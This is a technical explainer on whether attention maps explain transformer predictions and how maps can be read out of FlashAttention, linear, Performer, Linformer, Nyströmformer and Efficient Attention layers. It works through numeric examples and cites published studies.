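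The separator in this example is an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of weight but contributes little content. Sinks are useful because softmax makes the weights in each row add up to 1. Suppose a head connects verbs to their objects and the current verb has no object. The head cannot give every token a weight of zero, but it can put most of the weight on a token with a very short value vector, which adds almost nothing to the output. Clark and colleagues had suggested that BERT uses separators in this way, and the separator's short value vectors support this. In models that read from left to right, the first token often becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it.

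A sink can still affect the output through the weight it absorbs. Removing the separator from the example and rescaling the other weights would raise the weight on "not" from 0.20 to 0.67, more than tripling its contribution. A deletion test could therefore rank the separator as important even though it supplied almost no content.

In a German–English translation transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues also obtained more accurate word alignments from the contributions than from the raw weights. The correction is still incomplete, because a vector's length doesn't reflect its direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel each other out, yet both tokens would look important.

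### Different maps with the same output

An attention head's output has as many entries as a value vector, often 64 or 128. If the text has many more tokens than that, different sets of attention weights can produce exactly the same output.

Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. One map highlights the outer tokens and the other highlights the middle one, but the rest of the model receives the same number. A trained model computes only one map for each input, but part of that map may have no effect on anything that follows.

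*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) removes that part by splitting each row of weights into a component that gives zero when multiplied by the values and a remainder that produces the entire output. The remainder, called effective attention, is 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for both maps in the example. These numbers don't add up to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so a reader cannot treat them as shares.

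Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared ordinary and effective attention maps in BERT models trained for five language tasks. They used an image classifier to sort the maps by visual pattern. Vertical stripes, which usually mean that most tokens attend to a separator or similar marker, made up 18 to 36 per cent of the ordinary maps and 5 to 15 per cent of the effective ones. The effective maps placed more weight on nouns, verbs and other words. The method therefore removes much of the attention to sinks, but requires an extra matrix decomposition for each of BERT's 144 heads.

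In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) reject the argument that attention cannot explain predictions because many maps fit the same output. They use a different correction, efficient attention, which keeps each row's sum at 1. In the three-token example, the corrected maps both give each token a weight of one third. Any two maps that produce the same head output have the same efficient version, so each output again corresponds to one map.

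Naim and Asher tested this on LSTM classifiers like those in the 2019 studies. When Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method closely reproduced the original predictions, the efficient versions of the original and adversarial maps were also close. Some apparently contradictory maps may therefore differ mainly in parts that have no effect on the output. This is a fair reply to the mathematical argument and weakens the claim that alternative maps make attention meaningless.

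The correction has limits, though. Efficient weights can be negative, which makes them harder to read than ordinary ones, although Naim and Asher claim to prove otherwise. For example, with values of 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. In short texts, which usually have fewer tokens than value entries, the correction generally changes nothing and so cannot reconcile two different maps. Even a one-to-one match with a head's output is little guide to the final prediction, because later layers can turn different head outputs into the same answer. Naim and Asher also found that efficient weights tend to be fairly even, so the map highlights very little. This evenness may explain why equal weights worked so well in some of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests.

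### Positions that hold more than one token

Correcting for the length and redundancy of the values does not undo the mixing of tokens from layer to layer. Jain and Wallace compared LSTM models, which mix information between words before attention combines them, with models in which a simple layer processed each word separately. The correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM models and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the simpler ones. On long film reviews, the correlation was 0.37 for the LSTM model and about 0.65 for the simpler one. The attention mechanism was the same, but each vector in the simpler models represented one word, so a weight on the vector was much closer to a weight on the word.

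A transformer is like the simple model only in its first layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* found that after that, self-attention strongly mixes a token's own contribution with its context. A learned transformation followed by a search for the nearest input vector can often recover the original token, but a large attention weight on its position may still be due to the context mixed into it. Attention rollout and relevance propagation are both meant to trace such mixtures back to the input.

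### Evidence from newer models

Recent tests of attention in large transformers have had mixed results. *AnswerMap* (2026) applied a deletion test to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that answers questions about images. It divided each image into 64 squares, greyed out the eight with the most attention, and asked the question again. For questions about text in photographs, this changed 18.8 per cent of the answers that had been correct, compared with 8.2 per cent for eight random squares. The figure was 53.4 per cent for squares chosen by the paper's own method, which checks one strip of the image at a time by asking the model whether the relevant object is there.

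On more general questions, attention did slightly worse than random squares, at 3.0 per cent against 4.5. *AnswerMap* attributes part of the problem to sinks. The experimenters had chosen the attention layer that did best on a different task, pointing at described objects, so another layer might have done better. Weighting the heads separately, as AT2 does, might also have helped.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from translation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) took relevance maps from a trained teacher model and gave them to a student model as it was trained from scratch to translate, reasoning that a better map of the teacher's behaviour should help the student more. They compared eight kinds of map, including attention, several gradient methods and value zeroing, which sets one token's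 value vector to zero and measures how much another position's vector changes.

For German to English, the student scored 25.8 BLEU without a map. Using the best way to combine maps with its own attention scores, it reached 45.8 with either attention or value zeroing, and 35.4 with integrated gradients. Random maps lowered the score to 23.0. Having the student reproduce the teacher's own translations instead of human ones comes closer to testing faithfulness. On that task, attention raised its score from 54.6 to 75.4, and integrated gradients to 67.3.

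Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed each map from the source sentence and the finished translation, and gave it to the student during testing as well as training. The student therefore had information about the answer, so these scores do not measure ordinary translation quality. The comparison may also favour attention, because the student uses every map inside its own attention layers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce the maps. The maps it reproduced most accurately, judged by the top three source tokens for each translated word, also helped the student most. Attention may therefore have done well partly because its maps have a form that transformers can easily use. The experiment shows that attention maps contain useful information about how source and translation correspond, but not that they describe the teacher's reasoning better than gradients do.

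A second teacher, mBART, had an attention sink at the last token of the source sentence, which received high weights whichever word mBART was translating. For German to English, mBART's attention maps raised the student's BLEU score from 26.1 to 39.0 when the student multiplied them by its own attention scores, but the other three ways of using them lowered it slightly. Value zeroing raised the score to 51.4, probably because it accounts for the content of the values as well as their weights.

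Both sides of the debate can accept that an attention weight gives the exact weight one head in one layer puts on a token, but is uncertain evidence of which tokens the whole model relied on.

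## What happens to the map under each kind of faster attention?

FlashAttention uses ordinary softmax weights but doesn't store them. Linear attention also has a weight for every pair of tokens, but it defines that weight with a different formula, and the map is usually flatter. Low-rank methods such as Linformer assign weights to blends of tokens, and Efficient Attention builds a few maps that all queries share. In both cases, recovering the weight for a single token requires multiplying two or more matrices.

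A small example makes the differences easier to see. It comes from LambdaClass' *Efficient attention explained*, a tutorial by a software company, and has one query and four keys:

q = (2, 1, 3)

k₁ = (1, 0, 1), k₂ = (0, 1, 0), k₃ = (2, 1, 3), k₄ = (1, 1, 0)

The third key is identical to the query. The query-key products are 5, 1, 14 and 3. Softmax attention divides them by √3, since the vectors have three entries, and produces weights of about 0.005, 0.001, 0.992 and 0.002.

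### Rebuilding the rows that FlashAttention discards

For each row, FlashAttention ends up with the largest scaled score, m, and the sum of the exponentials, ℓ, taken after subtracting m from every score. These two numbers are enough to rebuild any weight from its query and key:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d − mᵢ) / ℓᵢ

Suppose FlashAttention reads the four keys in two blocks. In the first block, the largest scaled score is 2.887 and the sum is 1.099. In the second, they are 8.083 and 1.002. FlashAttention multiplies the first sum by exp(2.887 − 8.083), or about 0.0055, to put it on the same scale as the second, and adds the two. It ends with m = 8.083 and ℓ = 1.008. The weight on the third key is therefore 1/1.008, or 0.992, exactly as before.

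Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, kept these numbers for training, not interpretation. Training needs the attention weights a second time to calculate how to adjust the model, and their method rebuilds the weights block by block instead of fetching them from memory. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens, this raised the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The model learned from these rebuilt weights, and a map made from them is as good as a stored one, apart from rounding.

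The compute and memory required depend on how much of the map someone wants. A single row takes one query-key product per token. For Qwen3.8-27B at its full context length of 262,144 tokens, the rows for one answer token in all 384 softmax heads hold about 100 million weights, or 200 megabytes at two bytes each. The complete map of just one head would take up to 137 gigabytes. Attribution tools like AT2 need only the rows for the answer, so FlashAttention is a minor obstacle for them. Attention rollout is harder because it uses every row in every layer.

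### The weights inside linear attention

Linear attention has its own formula for the weights. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

weight(i, j) = φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ) / Σₗ φ(qᵢ)·φ(kₗ)

Their only condition is that the products must not be negative. They chose the feature function φ(x) = ELU(x) + 1, which adds 1 to each positive entry of a vector and replaces each negative entry x with eˣ. All entries are then positive, so all the weights are too.

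In the example, φ(q) is (3, 2, 4), and the four keys become (2, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1), (3, 2, 4) and (2, 2, 1). Their dot products with φ(q) are 16, 11, 29 and 14, which add up to 70. Dividing by this total gives weights of 0.23, 0.16, 0.41 and 0.20. The third key still has the largest weight, but it is now 2.6 times the second key's weight, down from about 1,800 times.

The entropy of a row, −Σ w ln w over its weights w, measures this flattening. It is zero when one token has all the weight and, for four tokens, reaches a maximum of 1.39 when they share the weight equally. The softmax row has an entropy of 0.05 and the linear row 1.32.

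The flat row shows the weights the linear layer actually uses to mix the values, and the layer has no sharper row behind it. If the four values were 10, 20, 30 and 40, the flat weights would give the layer's output of 25.9, while the softmax weights would give 29.9. Putting the layer's queries and keys into the softmax formula would produce a much sharper map, but that map would describe a calculation the layer never performs.

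An experiment with image models supports the idea that queries and keys are suited to the attention formula they were learned with. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026; *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*) copied the matrices that produce queries, keys and values from trained softmax models into five linear designs, then trained those designs on seven datasets. Copying gave no reliable advantage over starting from random numbers. With the largest models on ImageNet, a standard photograph-classification test, it raised accuracy from 79.6 to 79.8 per cent for the ELU design but lowered it from 76.5 to 75.6 per cent for a similar one. Training the linear layers to imitate softmax attention worked better.

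A flat map is also easier to misread than a sharp one, because differences in the length of the value vectors matter more. With the softmax weights, the second value vector would have to be about 1,800 times as long as the third to contribute as much. With the linear weights, three times as long is enough, since 11 × 3 is more than 29. Ranking tokens by weight can then easily give a different order from ranking them by contribution.

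### How to read a map out of a linear layer

If the keys are still in memory, computing one row of the linear map takes about as much computation as one row of a softmax map. But when a model generates text one token at a time, it doesn't keep the keys. Katharopoulos and colleagues' decoder stores only the recurrent state and a running total of the vectors φ(kⱼ). In the example, that total is (8, 7, 8). Its dot product with φ(q) is 70, which the layer divides by. The individual terms, 16, 11, 29 and 14, can't be recovered from the total because many other sets of keys would produce the same one.

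Anyone who still has the text can undo this loss by running the model over it again and saving the keys. But if φ doesn't lengthen the vectors, the saved keys take up about half the space of the KV cache that linear attention was meant to remove.

Someone who can choose the values can recover the map without the keys. In *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020) ran each attention layer twice with the same queries and keys. The first run used the real values. In the second, the value of token j was a one-hot vector, with a 1 in place j and 0 everywhere else. In the example, the values become (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, so its output is (0.23, 0.16, 0.41, 0.20), the row of the map. Choromanski and colleagues checked the method on an ordinary transformer,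 and it returned exactly the map the model had computed.

The readout works for any layer whose output is a weighted sum of values, including recurrences with decay or the delta rule, regardless of how the code computes that sum. The one-hot vectors have as many entries as there are tokens, so the work needed to produce a complete map again grows with the square of the sequence length.

Parts of the map take much less computation than the whole. Setting token j's value to 1 and all others to 0 makes one pass return column j, the weight that each later token gives to token j. The computation grows only in proportion to the length. In a linear layer that isn't restricted to earlier tokens, computing the total weight each token receives also takes time proportional to the length. A program can divide each φ(qᵢ) by its row's total, add up the results, and take the dot product of the sum with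 each φ(kⱼ). This is the same reordering that makes linear attention fast. It can therefore answer questions such as "which tokens received the most weight overall?" without building the n-by-n table.

### A random estimate of the softmax map

Choromanski and colleagues' Performer is a linear-attention model that approximates the softmax weights. It draws random vectors ω from a normal distribution and computes features of the form exp(ω·x − ‖x‖²/2), where x is a query or key. The product of a query's feature and a key's feature, averaged over all possible draws, equals the exponential in the softmax formula. The model uses a limited number of draws, 256 by default, so its map is an estimate of the softmax map.

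Earlier random features used sines and cosines, so their estimates of attention weights could be negative. Their error grew as the true weight approached zero, where most weights in an attention map lie. Choromanski and colleagues found that training with these features was very unstable. With the exponential features, every estimate is positive and the error shrinks with the weight.

Large weights remain difficult. For independent draws, their formula for the error gives

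variance / (true value)² = (exp(‖x + y‖²) − 1) / number of draws

where x and y are the scaled query and key. For the query and the matching third key in the example, ‖x + y‖² is 32.3. With 256 draws, the standard deviation of the estimate is then about 650,000 times the true value. Nearly every set of draws would greatly underestimate the match, and a very rare one would overestimate it enormously. The example is extreme, and a model trained with these features can learn queries and keys that suit them. But the weakness is general. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) likewise concludes that random features blur attention that is concentrated on a few tokens.

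Small errors also accumulate from layer to layer. When Choromanski and colleagues put a trained transformer's parameters into a Performer, it needed some fine-tuning before they could use it. After fine-tuning, the Performer is a different model with its own maps. These maps also depend on the random draw, so two Performers with the same parameters but different draws would give different maps for the same sentence.

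### When the weights fall on blends of tokens

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Linformer*, found that the maps of RoBERTa, a BERT-like language model, contain a lot of repetition, especially in the higher layers. To form Linformer's k blends, they multiply the keys by a matrix E and the values by a matrix F. F states how much of each token's value went into each blend, so multiplying by F leads back to tokens:

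token map = (weights on blends) × F

In the example, suppose E and F are equal and produce two blends, where A is the average of the first two tokens and B is the average of the last two. The query's products with the blended keys are 3 and 8.5, and the softmax puts 0.04 on A and 0.96 on B. Multiplying by F gives token weights of 0.02, 0.02, 0.48 and 0.48. The fourth token, which had almost no weight under softmax, now has as much as the third because the layer can only attend to the two together.

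Averages are the easiest case to interpret. Linformer normally learns the entries of E and F, and they can be negative. If blend B were 1.2 times the third token minus 0.2 times the fourth, the token weights would be about 0.00, 0.00, 1.20 and −0.20. These weights correctly describe what the layer does with the values, but they are no longer shares, because one is negative. The layer still uses the fourth value by subtracting some of it, and a heat map that cuts off everything below zero would hide this.

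Wang and colleagues proved that suitable blends keep the head's output close to the original, but the individual weights can still be a poor match for the softmax weights they replace. In one proof, they fill the mixing matrix with random numbers, about half of them negative. With 256 blends, a row with all its weight on one token would keep roughly 1 on that token and gain random weights of about 0.06, positive or negative, on every other token. A trained Linformer learns its mixing matrices, so its maps may not look like this.

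A more basic limit is that E and F are fixed after training, so they mix tokens by position, whatever the words are. A blend that gives positions 40 and 41 equal shares does so in every text. All the token maps of a head are therefore combinations of the same k patterns of positions. The most compact version uses a single mixing matrix for all heads in all layers. With 256 blends for 512 tokens, it averaged 92.30 per cent on four language tasks, such as judging film reviews, compared with 92.25 per cent for an equivalent RoBERTa. These tasks evidently don't require a head to be able to single out any given token, though finding one password in a long document might.

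### The three tables of Nyströmformer

Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Nyströmformer*, summarise the queries as well as the keys. They pick a small number of landmark queries and landmark keys, which can be averages over stretches of the text, and replace the softmax map with a product of three smaller tables:

1. the weights of every real query on the landmark keys
2. the pseudoinverse of the landmark queries' weights on the landmark keys
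3. the weights of the landmark queries on every real key

A pseudoinverse is the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. Here it is used to express a real query's attention as a combination of the landmark queries' attention.

This example uses the averages from the Linformer case as its two landmark keys, and two invented landmark queries, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The real query puts 0.96 of its weight on the second landmark key, while the landmark queries put 0.57 and 0.81 on that key. No ordinary average of 0.57 and 0.81 reaches 0.96, so the calculation takes 1.64 times the second landmark query's weight and subtracts 0.64 times the first's. Combining their weights on the four real keys in the same way gives token weights of 0.03, −0.11, 1.13 and −0.05.

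These weights add up to 1, as they always do when the middle table has a true inverse, but two are negative. The approximation is far closer to the softmax row than linear attention was, at least in picking out the third token. Unlike Linformer's negative weights, these come from extrapolating beyond the landmarks, and with other landmarks, different weights would be negative. If the middle table has an inverse, a query that matches a landmark query gets its exact softmax row, so the quality of a Nyströmformer map can vary from row to row within one head.

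For both methods, the one-hot readout returns these token maps directly, including their negative weights. The layer multiplies the values by these weights, so clipping or rescaling them to look like softmax weights would make the map less accurate.

### Maps that belong to no token

Efficient Attention (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), designed for images, replaces the single softmax with two. It applies one to the entries of each query and the other to each column of the key table, that is, to the first entries of all the keys, then to the second entries, and so on. Each column then holds positive numbers that add up to 1 over the whole input, so it is itself a map. There is one such global map for each entry of a key. All queries share these maps, and the entries of a query are only the weights used to combine them.

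The example has three global maps. The last row of the table is the sum of the rows above it, each multiplied by the query's share.

| | Query's share | k₁ | k₂ | k₃ | k₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global map 1 | 0.245 | 0.197 | 0.072 | 0.534 | 0.197 |
| Global map 2 | 0.090 | 0.109 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Global map 3 | 0.665 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.810 | 0.040 |
| Token weights | | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.696 | 0.102 |

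The row's entropy is 0.94, between those of softmax and linear attention. Its weights are positive and add up to 1. No query can give the third key more weight than the 0.81 it has in global map 3, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. LambdaClass describes the general effect as a loss of sharp focus on specific positions and gives it as a reason why developers of leading language models still prefer softmax attention.

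Shen and colleagues call their method mathematically equivalent to ordinary attention, but they prove this only for a version that divides the products by the number of tokens and uses no softmax. They argue that the version in the table closely approximates ordinary attention because its rows also add up to 1. This is weak support, since the linear row from earlier also adds up to 1. Their stronger evidence is that swapping the two kinds of attention hardly changed accuracy at finding objects in photographs.

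They interpret each global map as covering one aspect of the image, such as the people or the background. A pixel on a person would draw mainly on the summary of the people, while a pixel at the edge of an object could draw on both the object and the background to sharpen the contrast. Among the maps from a trained object detector, they point to one that tends to cover the foreground, another the central parts of objects and a third their outlines. Reducing the number of global maps from 128 to 32 made almost no difference to accuracy. They take this as a sign that most attention maps are mixtures of a few templates. *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026), which uses the method to estimate tree heights, also interprets the keys as maps of where a feature occurs.

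A few dozen global maps are much easier to look through than one map for each of thousands of pixels. But Shen and colleagues show only three maps for each of four photographs, which is too few to tell how many of the others have a recognisable subject. A global map also shows what the layer gathered into one summary, and a pixel may give that summary a share of nearly zero, so the map isn't a relevance map for any particular output. Explaining one pixel's output still requires combining the maps using that pixel's query, as in the last row of the table.

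### Reading maps of proteins and cells

Choromanski and colleagues used their one-hot readout on a Performer trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. For one well-studied cattle protein, many heads put their weight on neighbouring amino acids, and some put it on the same positions for every query. One head favoured the first amino acid, much like an attention sink. Researchers had already seen such patterns in softmax transformers.

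Choromanski and colleagues also combined the maps from 800 proteins to estimate which amino acids the model treats as similar. Aspartate and glutamate came out as similar, as did phenylalanine and tyrosine, and a standard similarity table also ranks both pairs as close. So a linear model's maps can contain real biochemistry. However, they didn't remove the highly weighted amino acids to see whether the predictions changed, so the comparison only tests whether the maps are plausible.

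The accuracy figures from the same experiments show that a map can be useful without resembling a softmax map. On familiar protein families, a Performer with a simple ReLU feature function, which does not approximate softmax, filled in 36.1 per cent of missing amino acids correctly. The ordinary transformer filled in 33.3 per cent correctly, and the Performer that approximates softmax 33.0 per cent. On unfamiliar families, the ordinary transformer was slightly ahead at 25.1 per cent, compared with 24.1 per cent for the ReLU Performer and 23.5 per cent for the softmax Performer.

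Biologists have drawn more specific conclusions from such maps. scBERT, the model in *scBERT as a large-scale pretrained deep language model for cell type annotation*, identifies a cell's type from its gene activity. Each gene is a token, so the inputs are long, and *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing* explains that scBERT uses the Performer design to handle them. scBERT's developers read out the maps with one-hot values, averaged them over all heads and layers, and summed the weight each gene received. The top genes included known markers of the cell types, which the developers took as evidence that the model's decisions are interpretable.

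A biologist would hope to see known markers, so finding them is again mainly evidence that the ranking is plausible. Averaging over layers also ignores how tokens mix from layer to layer. Summing a column discards the query, so the ranking shows which genes received attention weight in general, not which ones decided the cell's label.

*Systematic evaluation of single cell foundation model interpretability* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the whole approach. It reports that attention maps from two other single-cell models, scGPT and Geneformer, reflect biology, with protein interactions in early layers and gene regulation in later ones. But the maps added nothing to predictions of the effects of disturbing a gene. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, links between genes taken from attention scored 0.70, while simple measures of individual genes scored 0.81 to 0.88. Switching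 off the heads that seemed to track gene regulation didn't make the models' predictions worse.

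## How closely do linear attention maps match softmax maps, and can training close the gap?

Linear attention maps usually differ greatly from the softmax maps they replace. Training can close much of the gap but not all of it. In the best-documented case, a trained design's mismatch with softmax was about 86 per cent smaller than a standard fixed design's on text like its training text, and about 69 per cent smaller on a different kind of text.

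A close match between the maps matters most when people convert a trained softmax model into a linear one. If the new layers reproduce the old attention weights, people can keep reading the maps as before.

### Three measures of the mismatch

The first measure is the entropy used earlier, which is higher for flatter rows. Researchers often call low-entropy rows "spiky". The maximum entropy for a row of n tokens is ln n, so *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) divides by ln n to give a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier example with four keys, the softmax row scores 0.04 and the linear row 0.95.

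Nahshan, Kampeas and Haleva (2024), in *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration*, tracked the attention entropy of a small language model during training. Entropy stayed high in the first layers and fell almost to zero in the middle layers. They designed a linear attention whose entropy changes with the spread of the scores much as softmax's does. But entropy doesn't depend on which token has the largest weight. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have the same entropy as weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, so two maps can be equally concentrated and still highlight different words.

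Monotonicity means that a larger query-key product always gives a larger weight. Softmax has this property, but many feature functions break it. For example, the query (1, −3) has products of 6 and 2 with the keys (0, −2) and (2, 0), so softmax gives the first key about 17 times as much weight as the second. With the ELU + 1 feature function, the second key gets about three times as much weight as the first. The first key's large product comes from multiplying two negative numbers, and ELU + 1 turns both into small positive ones.

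The third measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two rows token by token. If p is the softmax row and w the linear row, the divergence for token i is

KL = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ)

The divergence is zero only when the rows are identical, and it grows fastest when w gives little weight to tokens that p weights heavily. For the two rows in the four-key example, it is 0.83. When softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token, the divergence is roughly −ln of the weight that the linear row gives that token. A divergence of 0.17 then means a linear weight of about 0.84, and 1.2 means about 0.30.

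### Why random features miss the peaks

A short calculation explains why Performer's random features estimate large attention weights so badly.

Let x and y be a query and a key, each divided by the fourth root of d, so that x·y is the scaled score. For one random vector ω, the product of their features is

Z = exp(ω·(x + y) − (‖x‖² + ‖y‖²)/2)

When the entries of ω are independent standard normal draws, the average of exp(ω·u) is exp(‖u‖²/2). Setting u = x + y shows that the average of Z is exp(x·y), the correct value. Setting u = 2(x + y) shows that the average of Z² is exp(‖x + y‖²) times the square of the correct value. Dividing by that square and subtracting 1 gives the relative variance of Z, and averaging over m independent draws divides it by m. The result is the error formula from the previous section, (exp(‖x + y‖²) − 1) / m.

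The sum x + y is longest when the query and key point in the same direction, which is also when the true weight is largest. The next table applies the formula to vectors with a squared length of 2. The typical error is the square root of the relative variance.

| Query and key | Scaled score | True exponential | Typical error with 256 draws | Draws needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 2 | 7.39 | 341% | about 298,000 |
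| Right angles | 0 | 1.00 | 46% | about 5,400 |
| Opposite directions | −2 | 0.14 | 0% | 1 |

For any positive score s, ‖x + y‖² is at least 4s whichever vectors x and y produce it, so the relative variance is at least (exp(4s) − 1)/m for m draws. At a score of 3, the typical error with 256 draws is at least 25 times the true value, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take more than 16 million draws. Drawing the random vectors at right angles to one another, as Choromanski and colleagues do, can reduce the error somewhat.

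A model trained with these features from the start can keep the error down by learning smaller queries and keys, but doing so also shrinks the scores, which flattens the rows of the attention map.

### Training a layer to imitate softmax

Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine*, looked for the properties that earlier linear maps lacked. Their first test was associative recall, in which a model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys and has to produce its value. Softmax attention did this perfectly. ELU + 1, Performer and cosFormer (a linear design that favours nearby tokens) each scored 17 per cent, and their maps had much higher entropy than softmax's.

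To test whether spikiness was responsible, they tried a feature function that replaces each entry x with exp(tx), where a larger t makes the map spikier. The model failed the task with t = 1 and solved it with t = 2. This is better evidence than the correlation alone because only t changed. But the task consists of finding one item, so a flat map was always likely to do badly.

Spikiness alone was not enough to preserve an existing model's performance after conversion. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues took a BERT model trained on the CoLA dataset to judge whether sentences are grammatical, replaced its softmax attention and trained it further. The original model scored 58.8 on a correlation scale with a maximum of 100. The spiky function with t = 2 scored 50.0, cosFormer 39.9, ELU + 1 28.1 and Performer 24.7. They attribute the remaining gap to a lack of monotonicity. The model's existing parameters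 were learned with softmax, where raising a query-key product raises the weight, but with these functions raising the product can lower the weight. This explanation is plausible, but the functions also differ in other ways.

A second-degree polynomial approximation to the exponential was spiky and monotonic over the range of scores in this BERT model. It solved associative recall and scored 58.4 on CoLA. However, it is slow because it turns a vector of d entries into one of 1 + d + d² entries.

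Hedgehog, their own design, keeps the vectors short and learns the feature function instead:

φ(x) = exp(Wx + b)

The exponential applies to each entry separately, and every head in every layer learns its own W and b. The training signal is the softmax map itself. For token i, the loss is the cross-entropy between the softmax weights p and the linear weights w:

Lᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln wᵢⱼ

The cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the softmax row plus the KL divergence. The learned function can't change the softmax row, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence. Computing the loss requires the softmax weight of every pair of tokens, so this stage of training is still quadratic in sequence length, although the finished layer is not.

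The table gives the KL divergence from softmax on CoLA and three other language datasets. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing, in MNLI whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question. WikiText-103 is a large collection of Wikipedia articles. The "trained ReLU" column shows results for an older, less spiky feature function trained with the same loss.

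| Dataset | Hedgehog trained on CoLA | Hedgehog trained on WikiText-103 | Trained ReLU (CoLA) | ELU + 1 | Performer | cosFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.172 | 0.352 | 0.191 | 1.223 | 1.293 | 1.196 |
| MRPC | 0.663 | 0.485 | 1.128 | 2.165 | 2.234 | 1.982 |
| MNLI | 0.345 | 0.382 | 0.613 | 1.510 | 1.581 | 1.338 |
| QNLI | 0.671 | 0.444 | 1.126 | 1.968 | 2.069 | 1.817 |

Performer was designed to approximate softmax, but its maps matched softmax maps slightly less closely than those of ELU + 1, which was not designed to do so. On CoLA, most of the improvement came from the training loss, since the trained ReLU function matched softmax almost as closely as Hedgehog did. Hedgehog's exponential mattered more on new datasets, where the ReLU function's divergence from softmax was much higher than Hedgehog's.

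Hedgehog's match weakened on new text too. Its divergence rose from 0.172 on CoLA to 0.663 on MRPC, a factor of 3.9. MRPC maps seem harder to match in general, since the divergence of ELU + 1 also rose, but only by a factor of 1.8, so part of Hedgehog's increase probably comes from training on one kind of sentence. Training on WikiText-103 gave a worse match on CoLA but a better one on MRPC and QNLI, so varied training text is the better choice when the maps need to be readable across different kinds of text.

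The divergence between linear and softmax maps barely changed with sequence length, staying between 0.181 and 0.190 when Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues joined CoLA sentences into sequences of 256 to 4,096 tokens. But the joined sentences are short and unrelated, so they don't test whether a layer can reproduce a sharp attention peak on a passage thousands of tokens back.

The gap in task performance almost disappeared. Converted BERT models kept 99.3 per cent of the original performance on average over eight tasks, and on CoLA the converted model scored 59.2, slightly above the original. A converted Llama-2 7B scored 47.4 for overlap with human summaries, compared with 51.1 for the softmax version and 2.8 for an earlier conversion method. But after the imitation stage, conversion trains the model further on its task, and nothing in this last stage keeps the maps close to softmax. A good task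 score therefore doesn't guarantee that the maps match.

Hedgehog can also learn spiky attention maps without being trained to imitate softmax maps. Trained from scratch on associative recall with only the standard next-token objective, it reached 100 per cent accuracy. On WikiText-103, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 20.8, compared with 18.6 for softmax attention and 25.6 or more for earlier linear designs.

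### Query length and identical rows

Two groups working on image models attribute the flatness of linear maps to the division that makes the weights add up to 1. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Magnitude Neglect in Linear Attention*, point out that the magnitude of φ(q) cancels in this division. Doubling φ(q) doubles every query-key product and their total, so the weights stay the same. In softmax attention, doubling the query squares the ratio between two weights, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. A softmax head can therefore concentrate on a few tokens when the query's magnitude is large and spread its weight when it is small.

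In the four-key example, shrinking the query to a tenth of its length lowers the third key's softmax weight from 0.99 to 0.39. With ELU + 1, the weight falls only from 0.41 to 0.40. The small drop comes from a slight change in the direction of φ(q) when the query shrinks.

Fan and colleagues tested the idea by rescaling every query in DeiT-T, a small softmax image model, to a length of 1. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.2 to 70.0 per cent, close to the 69.8 per cent of the linear version, and the maps became much smoother. Rescaling the queries also tends to shrink the scores, so the test doesn't show whether these changes came from making the queries equal in length or from making the scores smaller.

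Han, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Divide*, prove that two different queries always produce different softmax rows, as long as the keys are varied enough. With linear attention, there are always some different queries that produce the same row. They counted how often this happened in DeiT-T, treating two vectors as equal if they differed by less than 0.001. It almost never happened with softmax attention, but many images had more than 32 cases with linear attention. When they made it happen in the softmax model, accuracy fell from 72.2 to as low as 69.9 per cent.

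For someone reading the map, identical rows are not an error. The layer really does treat the two queries alike, and the map shows it. Reading becomes harder with the remedy, in which Han and colleagues replace the division with a subtraction:

weight(i, j) = φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ) − (average product in the row) + 1/n

These weights still add up to 1, but they can be negative, so they can no longer be read as shares. In the four-key example, with products of 16, 11, 29 and 14, they would be −1.25, −6.25, 11.75 and −3.25, though a trained model's weights need not be this extreme. In Swin-T, a larger image model, the subtraction raised accuracy from 77.3 to 79.8 per cent with a ReLU feature function. With no feature function, ordinary linear attention failed, with 0.2 per cent accuracy, while the subtraction version reached 80.2 per cent.

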